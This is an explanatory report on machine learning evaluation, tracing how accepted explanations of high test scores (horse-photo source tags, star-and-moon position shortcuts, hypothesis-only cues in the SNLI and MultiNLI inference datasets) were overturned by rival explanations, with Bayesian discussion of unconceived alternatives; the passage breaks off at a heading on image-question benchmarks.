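# Machine learning cases where accepted explanations of success fell to unconsidered alternatives

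## What a high test score does and does not explain

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs from examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Researchers judge the resulting program, called a model, by its score on a test. When the score is high, they usually explain it by saying that the model has learned to recognise objects, follow an argument or detect a disease. In a number of documented cases, this accepted explanation was wrong or incomplete, because a rival explanation that was not considered in the original evaluation would have accounted for much the same score.

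*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that did well on horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its collection carried a source tag, a small caption in the corner, and the classifier relied on it. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture made the classifier stop labelling it as a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from car to horse. The tags had been in a public collection for almost a decade before anyone noticed them. The score correctly measured how well the classifier labelled the test photographs, but people wrongly took it as evidence that the classifier had learned to recognise horses.

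### What the held-out test measures

A classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the formula on examples that people have already labelled, compares each output with the label, and changes the numbers to reduce the errors. A program could succeed at this by memorising the examples, so researchers use a held-out test, which measures accuracy on labelled examples that come from the same source but were kept out of training.

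The practice owes much of its standing to a funding problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to DARPA, the American military research agency, which had funded early work on artificial intelligence and been promised a great deal in return. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Twenty years later the agency still had trouble telling whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what was later called the Common Task Framework, which combined a narrowly stated problem, public data for building models and scoring on unseen data. Researchers began reporting error rates on particular tasks instead of making claims about machines that see. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that researchers have since gone back to basing broad claims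 on those error rates, a use the tests' designers never intended.

The error rate itself has an exact definition. For a model f and n held-out examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, the average error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the label. In the simplest case, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so R̂ is the share of wrong answers. A classifier that mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs has an average error of 0.10 and therefore a score of 90%.

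Nobody cares much about those particular thousand photographs. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average error over the whole population that the examples came from, the figure one would reach with an endless supply of new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the average error to stand in for the expected error. The test examples must be independent of the model, so that none of them helped to train it. They must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the same one to which the expected error refers. And there must be enough of them. With 1,000 photographs and an average error of 0.10, the usual formula for sampling error gives a standard error of about 0.0095, so the expected error probably lies within two percentage points of the measured one. With 100 photographs the margin grows to about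 six points. The conditions can bend a little: if researchers repeatedly adjust their models after looking at the same test set, the estimate may survive, but with wider margins.

This is a strong result. Besides forecasting one model's error, it lets researchers compare two models, or two training methods, by their expected errors. But these forecasts and comparisons are only about scores, because the formula represents the model only by its outputs f(x). It leaves out how the model gets from a photograph to a label, and which photographs it got wrong. To use the score to support a claim about recognising horses, or about image classification in general, a researcher has to add assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka organise these assumptions using validity theory, a body of work on interpreting psychological tests.

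### Two rules with the same score

To see what a high test score can leave unexplained, suppose a held-out test contains 1,000 photographs, half of them of horses, and source tags are much more common than in the real collection.

| | Tag in the corner | No tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 450 | 50 |
| No horse | 50 | 450 |

One possible rule outputs "horse" for every tagged photograph and "no horse" for the rest. It is right about 450 tagged horses and 450 untagged pictures of other things, so it scores 90%. Another rule uses the animal's appearance. It also scores 90%, because it gets a tenth of the pictures wrong, perhaps when a fence hides the horse or a donkey looks like one at dusk.

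Suppose someone now crops the tags out of all 1,000 photographs. The object rule still scores 90%, but the tag rule falls to 50%, which is chance level, because it outputs "no horse" every time and is correct only for the 500 pictures without a horse.

A larger test from the same source would not distinguish the two rules, because even a million photographs would only show more precisely that both are 90% accurate. But the rules do differ on individual photographs. In 100 of the 1,000, the tag and the animal don't match, because 50 horses have no tag and 50 tagged pictures have no horse. The tag rule is wrong about all 100, while the object rule is right about roughly 90 of them, provided its mistakes have nothing to do with tags. A researcher who sorted the errors by the presence of a tag would see this difference immediately, without collecting new data, but would have to think of the tag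 first.

### How far a score should raise confidence

Surely a high score is still some evidence that the model learned its task? It can be, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows on what the amount depends. Let T be the explanation "it learned the task" and E the observed score. Then

P(T | E) = P(T) P(E | T) / [P(T) P(E | T) + P(not-T) P(E | not-T)]

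The left side is the posterior, the probability of the explanation after the test. P(T) is the prior, its probability before the test. Suppose the prior is 0.8 and a model that had learned the task would reach such a score with probability 0.9. Their product is 0.72. To calculate the posterior, we also need the probability of the score if the model did not learn the task.

If the accepted explanation has a prior probability of 0.8 and gives a high test score a probability of 0.9, its posterior after a high score depends on how probable that score is under the other explanations. If that probability is 0.1, the posterior is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. If it is 0.9, the posterior is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8, which equals the prior, so the score provides no evidence for the accepted explanation. If the other explanations make the score certain, the posterior drops slightly below the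 prior, to about 0.78.

Both figures can look reasonable. A researcher who considers only lucky guessing and memorisation as other explanations will choose something like 0.1, because neither is likely to succeed on the held-out test. One who has noticed the tags will choose a much higher figure. The figure depends on what the other explanations are, and these include some that nobody has listed.

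Philosophers use Abner Shimony's term "catch-all hypothesis" for all the hypotheses that scientists are not taking seriously, including those that have not occurred to them. Some of these hypotheses would make the evidence certain. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Wesley Salmon calls the probability of the evidence under the catch-all "totally intractable" and writes that estimating it would mean guessing at the future history of science.

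The prior of the catch-all is no easier to set. In an exchange reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed reserving a probability of ε for the hypotheses he had not specified and working as usual with the remaining 1 − ε. George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, although the letter usually stands for something negligible, and added that "choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley said he did not care what ε was, as long as it was not 1. Barnard's point also applies to the classifier, because the prior of 0.8 already assumes that all the unlisted explanations together have a probability of no more than 0.2.

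Darrell Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, describes how support for an old hypothesis falls when someone lists a new one that is plausible and predicts the evidence about as well. Suppose a colleague points out the tags to the researcher who started with the figure of 0.1 and arrived at 0.97. Of the 0.2 set aside for other explanations, the researcher assigns 0.15 to the tag rule, which would give the observed score with probability 0.9, and leaves 0.05 for everything else, which would give it with probability 0.1. The other explanations together now contribute 0.14 to the denominator instead of 0.02, and the posterior for learning the task falls to 0.84 without anyone running another test. If the tag rule had seemed so likely that the researcher revised the priors to 0.5 for the tag rule and 0.45 for learning the task, the posterior would have fallen to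 just under a half, again without another test.

Salmon's way round the difficulty is to stop asking how probable one explanation is and to compare two of them:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all cancels out when we compare the object rule with the tag rule. The original score has the same probability under each, so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay equal to the prior odds. But if a score of 90% after cropping has probability 0.9 under the object rule and 0.01 under the tag rule, it multiplies the odds in favour of the object rule by 90.

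Comparing rival explanations is useful, and researchers settled many of the disputes in this field that way. Rowbottom objects that an explanation's lead over the listed competitors has no obvious connection with its being true. A classifier that still scores well after the tag is cropped out might be relying on grass in the background. The comparison can rule out the tag, but it gives no reason to think that the tag was the last plausible rival.

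### Shortcuts

The tag rule is a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the standard test but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. The paper's example is the task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

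Most conceivable rules fail even on the training pictures. For example, a rule that outputs "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails because moons also have white pixels. Some of the rules that fit the training pictures fit no others, which is known as overfitting. A smaller set also passes a held-out test. This set includes both the intended solution, here a rule based on shape, and the shortcuts. Only a test on systematically different pictures separates them, because the intended solution still works there and the shortcuts fail.

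In the pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used for training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would have passed the held-out test. The simple three-layer network they trained did very well on new pictures with the old layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when they moved the stars and moons around, because it had learned position. This shortcut was harder to detect than the one in the horse example, because position and shape agreed in every held-out picture. Sorting the errors could not have exposed it, so the researchers had to make new pictures.

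Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer and position as the wrong one. The result also depended on the kind of network, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people mostly agree about stars and moons. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what people wanted the model to do. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that beat human scores at the Atari game Video Pinball without using the flippers. It moved the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting, though this would probably have ended the game on a physical table. The nudging was an excellent way to collect points, and it counts as a shortcut only for someone who took the score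 to show skill at pinball.

Shortcuts can arise without an odd accident like a caption on a fifth of the horse images. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts cows, and a network that relies on grass fails on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove such regularities, which seems right for any regularity in the source of the data.

Animals find shortcuts too. The best-known case is Hans, a horse shown in Berlin in the early 1900s, after whom the phenomenon is also called the Clever Hans effect. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that Hans, wearing large blinders, was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk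 of the head that questioners unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number.

A Clever Hans classifier gives right answers by using a cue irrelevant to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that researchers seldom define the term formally, and treats it as equivalent to relying on a shortcut.

### Unconceived and overlooked alternatives

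The gap in the Bayes calculation resembles what philosophers of science call the problem of unconceived alternatives. Kyle Stanford set it out in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001, online 2022), arguing that a theory may be better supported than every proposed competitor while the existing evidence supports some unproposed competitor equally well. The problem arises even if future evidence could separate the theories, provided that the same situation keeps recurring, as Stanford argues it has throughout the history of science. It is most serious for what *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* calls eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out the available theories until one remains and accept that one as true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, many philosophers agree with Philip Kitcher that the bare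 possibility of a rival is no reason to suspend belief, and that the doubter should first produce one. This is a fair reply to general scepticism, but in the machine learning cases somebody did produce a rival, and often a cheap experiment could then show how much of the score it explained.

On Stanford's account, the scientists in his historical examples failed to conceive of the later theory, rather than ignoring or dismissing it. Machine learning has cases of both kinds. An unconceived alternative is a rival explanation that nobody had formulated when researchers adopted the accepted one. An overlooked alternative is a rival that someone had already stated, but that those who accepted the first explanation did not consider or did not test. Reading more widely or running an existing check can deal with an overlooked alternative, but neither will reliably turn up an idea that no one has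 had.

Clever Hans is closer to a case of an overlooked alternative than the usual account suggests. Pfungst records that people had already tried to block the horse's view, first with a bolster fastened to the side of his face and then with blinders that were too small. In August 1904 a General Zobel told readers of a Berlin newspaper that Hans had answered correctly with his right eye covered. So people had already considered a visual signal, and a bad test had seemed to rule it out. The source tags look more like an unconceived alternative, since Lapuschkin and colleagues describe them as an artefact that had gone unnoticed.

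Even so, whether a rival explanation counts as unconsidered can depend on how it is worded. Researchers had worried for years about dataset bias, the possibility that a classifier might depend on some peculiarity of its image collection, but the discovery that one was reading a tag in the corner of horse photographs was new. The general worry applies to every model and doesn't point to a specific test. This report therefore classifies each of the following cases by whether anyone had stated the specific rival, one definite enough for an experiment, before the field accepted the first explanation.

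## Language inference: models that see only half of the question

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", a model should label "There are animals outdoors" as entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" as contradiction and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral. In 2018 three groups of researchers, working in parallel, trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, although the task seems to require reading the premise. On one of the field's main tests, such a classifier was right about two thirds of the time, compared with about one third for always guessing the same label.

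### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

The test came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it because earlier collections were too small for training neural networks, and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They used captions from a public photograph collection as premises and paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions illustrated the three kinds with the sentences about dogs quoted above. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs, divided almost equally among the three labels.

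To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and individual labels matched the majority label 89% of the time. So the labels were mostly right, but the check could not show whether workers could have guessed them from the hypothesis alone, because they always saw both sentences.

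*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed with MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and government documents. Five of the ten appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can measure how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text. The sources were new, but the collection method was nearly the same. Workers read a line and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

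### What researchers took the scores to show

The 2015 paper was fairly careful. Its best neural network scored 77.6% on SNLI. Bowman and colleagues reasoned that if training had made the network represent scene descriptions accurately, it should adapt easily to other inference data. They trained it further on SICK, an older and much smaller collection, and it reached 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone. Without the further training it scored only 46.7% on SICK, less than a model would get by always giving the most common label. They also published embarrassing errors. For example, every model they tried labeled "A man bit a dog" as following from a caption in which a German shepherd bites a man.

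By 2017 researchers were making larger claims about the task. Williams and colleagues wrote that the only difficult machine learning it requires is extracting good representations of what sentences mean, and that a model must handle quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity to succeed. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes two more claims from that year. Yoav Goldberg wrote in a book on neural networks that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". Nangia and colleagues, reporting on a competition that used MultiNLI, wrote that a system that performs well "needs to handle nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding." Goldberg's claim applies only to a perfect solution, which nobody had. The claim by Nangia and colleagues matters more here because it reflects the accepted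 explanation of high scores, which was that the models understood language.

The best models were already within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, and Williams and colleagues concluded that the test had become too easy. They attributed this to the captions, which describe concrete scenes and so lead to short, simple hypotheses. Their three baseline models scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, as one would expect if the captions were the cause. But workers wrote the hypotheses for both datasets under much the same instructions, so any clue to the label that came from those instructions would have carried over to MultiNLI.

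### A classifier that never sees the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues looked for such clues in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). The team included Samuel Bowman, first author of the SNLI paper and a co-author of the MultiNLI paper. They trained fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses and their labels, without the premises. A model trained without part of the input that the task is supposed to require is called a partial-input baseline.

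The classifier that did not see the premise was right on 67.0% of SNLI examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Two other classifiers that did not see the premise, one of them a neural network, gave similar results.

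Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns behind these scores annotation artifacts, meaning patterns left by the way people wrote or labelled the examples. To find them, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) p(class) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. Dividing both by p(word) gives p(class | word) / p(class), the factor by which seeing the word raises the probability of the label. With three equally common labels, a word independent of the label has a PMI of log 1, or 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1 using natural logarithms. Poliak and colleagues found that the label was contradiction in 88% of the cases where "sleeping" appeared, which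 gives a PMI of about 0.97.

Rare words can distort the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words and labels, because a word that occurs only once appears perfectly associated with one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each count. A word seen once, in a contradiction, then has a count of 101 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, so its PMI is close to zero.

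The words that came out on top suggest how the workers went about the job:

- Entailed hypotheses contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably substituted for the dog, guitar or beach in the premise.
- Neutral ones added details that were plausible but not given, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because".
- Contradictions contained "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contained "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

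The length of the hypothesis also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. This may be partly because workers sometimes wrote a true caption by deleting words from the original. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appeared in the premise, compared with only 0.2% of the others.

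The example in the workers' instructions may partly explain these patterns. Its true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors" and omits the number of dogs, and its possible caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that the example primed the workers, but they did not test this by giving other workers a different example.

No short list of words explains the 67%. The five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) later extracted short word patterns from the hypotheses, some with gaps, such as "There" followed by any one word and then "no". A classifier that used only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, almost as high as fastText. These cues don't make the individual examples wrong. If a dog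 is running through a field, an animal is outdoors, but the collection as a whole has too many entailments of this kind.

### The same test on ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on more datasets, ten in total. They changed InferSent, a neural network that had done well on SNLI, to read only the hypothesis, then trained and tested it separately on each dataset. In two of the datasets, people wrote the hypotheses to order. In five, people only labelled existing pairs, and in three, a program converted data made for another purpose.

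| Dataset | Where the pairs came from | Hypothesis only (%) | Commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Program converted other data | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | People labelled existing pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People labelled existing pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Program converted other data | 61.1 | 57.5 |
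| DPR | Program converted other data | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled existing pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labelled existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People labelled existing pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on the two datasets for which workers wrote the hypotheses, which is consistent with the idea that workers leave clues to the label in what they write. This can't fully explain the model's success, however, because it also scored 86.6% on SPR, where workers did not write the hypotheses. That was higher than the best published score for a model that saw both sentences.

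The reasons differed between datasets. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which is true, and "The campaign was sentient", which is false, and anyone who knows what the words mean can judge both without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because a model that has learned that campaigns are not sentient has learned something about the world. FN+ had a cruder flaw, because its makers produced many false hypotheses by replacing a word, which often made the sentence ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

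The results are harder to interpret for small datasets on which the hypothesis-only model gained nothing. On SICK, for example, it gave every item the same label. The hypotheses may contain no clues, or the network may have failed to find them in a few thousand examples.

Masatoshi Tsuchiya also trained a hypothesis-only classifier in 2018, and Poliak and colleagues describe his results as similar to theirs.

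### What the scores of one model prove

The success of a premise-blind classifier shows that the clues exist, but not whether a model that sees both sentences relies on them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy items, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard items, which it had not. They then tested three strong models on each part. The best of these on SNLI, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

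About 67% of the items are easy, so the results for 1,000 typical items look like this:

| | Right on 670 easy items | Right on 330 hard items | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-blind classifier | 670 | 0 | 670 |
| DIIN | 626 | 240 | 866 |
| Imaginary model, 86.5% on both parts | 580 | 285 | 865 |

DIIN's score on the hard items shows that it used the premise. The premise-blind classifier scores 0% on these items by definition, and DIIN got 72.7% of them right, so it was not following the same rule. A slightly better premise-blind rule could not explain the score either. The rule would have to be far better than any that researchers have trained, which score around 70% on SNLI as a whole.

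Gururangan and colleagues correctly write that the models owe most of their success to the easy items, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because there are more easy items than hard ones. DIIN got 72% of its right answers from easy items, and a model equally accurate on both kinds would get 67% of its right answers from them. The better evidence is that DIIN's accuracy was 20.7 points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones.

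One way to account for the gap is to suppose that DIIN gave the premise-blind answer on a share q of the items and was right with probability a on the rest, easy or hard. Then

q + (1 − q)a = 0.934 and (1 − q)a = 0.727

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives q = 0.207, and a is then about 0.92. On this assumption, DIIN ignored the premise on about a fifth of the items and was right on about 92% of the others. Ignoring the premise would therefore explain some of DIIN's score, but far from all of it.

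The hard items may also be harder for everyone. Pairs with a doubtful label are likely to end up among them, because any method will have difficulty predicting a label that makes little sense. In one hard item cited by Liu and colleagues, the premise describes a bare-chested man and the hypothesis "a gentleman with no chest hair". The official label is entailment, although a bare chest can be hairy. Some of the 20.7 points may come from such pairs, but the easy/hard split alone cannot show how many.

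Liu and colleagues re-sorted the SNLI test items, calling an item hard only if every strong word pattern in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label, and easy if every one pointed to the right label. They then removed from the training data all pairs whose hypotheses contained such a pattern, about a third of the total. They trained ESIM, another of the models that Gururangan and colleagues had tested, on the remaining pairs and, for comparison, on a random selection of the same size. Removing the patterns lowered accuracy on the easy items from 97.3% to 92.1% and raised it on the hard ones from 67.9% to 70.9%, so the patterns in the training data affected how the model answered. But a gap of 21 points remained, which could be due to clues not covered by these patterns or to the difficulty of the items.

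Later models did better on the hard items without any such treatment. Liu and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two networks that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text before seeing any inference data. On the hard items chosen by Gururangan and colleagues, BERT scored 80.3% and RoBERTa 82.7%. RoBERTa scored 91.7% on the whole test. The accepted explanation was therefore closer to the truth for the models of 2020 than for those of 2017, although the old test alone could not have shown this.

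### Whether anyone had thought of it before

The rival explanation is that a model can score well on these tests by predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Parts of this explanation were in print before SNLI, so it may not count as an unconceived alternative.

Gururangan and colleagues report that Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier had shown in 2014 that negation, word overlap and the use of more general words predicted the labels in SICK. Negation later turned up as a cue in SNLI too, but word overlap can only be seen by reading both sentences, so the 2014 finding did not yet show that the premise is unnecessary. Omer Levy and colleagues came closer in 2015. They studied models that judge whether one word is a more general term for another, as "animal" is for "dog", and found that the models relied on whether a word tended to be a general term, regardless of the other word. Levy later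 co-authored the paper on annotation artifacts.

Bowman and colleagues knew of the general danger. They remark in the SNLI paper that the partly automatic construction of SICK had introduced spurious patterns, and they present it as a merit of SNLI that people wrote all its sentences and labels. They also had most of what they needed for the decisive experiment. One of their models was a simple classifier with six types of feature, one of which recorded the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis, while the other five compared the two sentences. They reported that removing the comparisons of two-word sequences lowered the score from 78.2% to 71.6%, and that removing every feature based on particular words lowered it to 50.4%. They did not report the score with the hypothesis words alone, which would have been a partial-input baseline three years before such baselines were reported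 for SNLI.

The MultiNLI paper contains a similar near miss. In a version revised after the collection's release, Williams and colleagues note that 48% of development pairs with a negation are contradictions, and that SNLI shows a similar tendency. They add that their models may be using negation as a sign of contradiction, but treat this as one detail among many in a table of linguistic phenomena.

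By 2017, researchers had published the idea for related tasks. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Roy Schwartz and colleagues got the best results then known by ignoring the story and looking at the writing style of the endings. Researchers had also found that models could answer many questions about images from the wording of the question alone, as the next section discusses. Poliak and colleagues mention a student's course project that had independently found the same thing for SNLI itself.

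When SNLI came out in 2015, nobody appears to have suggested that a model could do well on it by seeing only half of the question, although a reader of Lai and Hockenmaier or of Levy could have arrived at the idea. By 2017, when researchers made the strongest claims for inference tests, it was an overlooked alternative. The same experiment had already succeeded on other tasks, and running it on SNLI required only deleting one column of the data.

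### Do models ignore the premise because they can?

Many readers concluded from the 2018 papers that models trained on such data do not reason about the premise at all. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that this does not follow. Rachel Rudinger had co-authored the paper on ten datasets. A person who learned the task from examples full of giveaway words might pick up the words and still learn to compare the sentences. A classifier that cannot see the premise has to rely on the hypothesis alone, so its success is little evidence of what another model does when it sees both sentences.

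They tested this by rewriting premises so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They chose SNLI test pairs that a premise-blind RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain giveaways. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which a girl walks an ox in a lush green field, but follows from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. One author edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label, and the other labelled them without knowing the intended answer.

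An ordinary RoBERTa trained on both sentences labeled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly, averaged over the six changes. A model that used only the hypothesis would have got nearly all of them wrong, because the cues still pointed to the old label. To check that the edits had not introduced new giveaway words, Srikanth and Rudinger also tested a bag-of-words model on both sentences, and it scored 16%.

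This is good evidence that RoBERTa used the premise, but the same model scored 91% on the ordinary test. Its accuracy also depended on how the label changed. It was right 90% of the time when the label went from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% of the time when it went from neutral to entailment, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70%. A neutral hypothesis typically contains an added detail, and RoBERTa often failed to accept that detail even when the new premise supported it. This looks very much like the influence of the old cue. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the premise, but doesn't prove it.

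Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found a way to run such a test without rewriting anything by hand. They take a pair that the model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replace the premise with a random one from another pair. For example, the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might now be paired with the premise "The dog barked". The right label for two unrelated sentences is almost always neutral, or "not entailed" in datasets with two labels, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They define a model's attentiveness as the share of its answers that change.

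The results depended heavily on the dataset. Models trained on RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset, changed their answers in 97% to 100% of cases. For twelve models trained on MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%, so even the model that changed its answers most often kept them almost a fifth of the time when the premise had become irrelevant. SNLI was unsuitable for the test because so many of its captions mention a man, a woman or a dog that two random sentences often seem to be about the same one. Neutral was the right label for only 70% of the pairs that Elazar and colleagues inspected.

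A strong partial-input baseline did not reliably predict low attentiveness. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, models that saw only part of the input did very well, but the attentiveness of models trained on the full input was 97.6% to 99.5%. This supports Srikanth and Rudinger's point that clues in the data do not determine how a model uses them. The MultiNLI results, however, count against the claim in their title, because models there often did ignore the context.

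Workers wrote every neutral hypothesis in MultiNLI while looking at its premise. A model trained on this data has rarely if ever seen two unrelated sentences, so some of its errors may occur because the test is unfamiliar. Elazar and colleagues showed that the behaviour is easy to change. They added randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to the training data of T5-large. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, but its accuracy on the standard MultiNLI development set stayed at 89.3%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

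High attentiveness doesn't prove understanding either. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could pass their test by checking whether the sentences share words. The HANS challenge set, described in a later section, was built to detect reliance on this rule. Similarly, the failure of a partial-input baseline shows only that one part of the input is not enough by itself. The full pair may still contain some other shortcut.

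### Inference data written by language models

Workers left clues because they were writing quickly and to a formula, so having language models write the sentences might avoid the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, along with about a third of the SNLI training premises, and obtained 133,629 training pairs from each model. The labels were of reasonable quality. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each collection by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama-2's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for the human-written pairs.

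The clues were much stronger in the data written by language models. A version of BERT that was given only the hypotheses scored 72% on the human-written data, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 was repetitive, using the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. A few such phrases are enough to label many examples, and a simple classifier needed far fewer words to do well on the machine-written data than on SNLI.

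The models' hypotheses also shared some patterns with the workers'. A premise-blind BERT trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on new human-written ones. GPT-4 tended to use "outdoors" and "person" for entailment and "sleeping" for contradiction. Many of the giveaway words, such as "sitting" and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, came from the instructions. This gives some support to the suspicion that the dog example had influenced the human workers, although language models are known to copy from their prompts and people may do so less.

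Proebsting and Poliak did not filter the sentences, and a more careful procedure might remove many of the clues. Without one, a test made this way would be a worse guide than SNLI was, because a model could score 96% on the GPT-4 pairs whether or not it used the premises.

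## Image questions answered without the image

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about a picture, such as what sport the people in it are playing. Soon after researchers published large collections of such questions in 2015, they found that question-only baselines, which are models given only the question, got many answers right because certain kinds of question usually have the same answer. For *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017), Yash Goyal and colleagues collected pairs of similar pictures that give different answers to the same question. So the rival explanation for a high score, that a model predicts the answer from the wording of the question, was familiar years before it came up again in 2025 and 2026.

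Vision-language models combine a language model with a component that encodes images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe the accepted explanation of these models' success as the assumption that higher accuracy on image benchmarks (standard tests) means greater visual understanding. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) likewise write that people often take high accuracy on chest X-ray questions as evidence that a model uses the X-ray. Both groups criticize this reading and may state it with fewer qualifications than its supporters would.

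### Benchmark scores with the images left out

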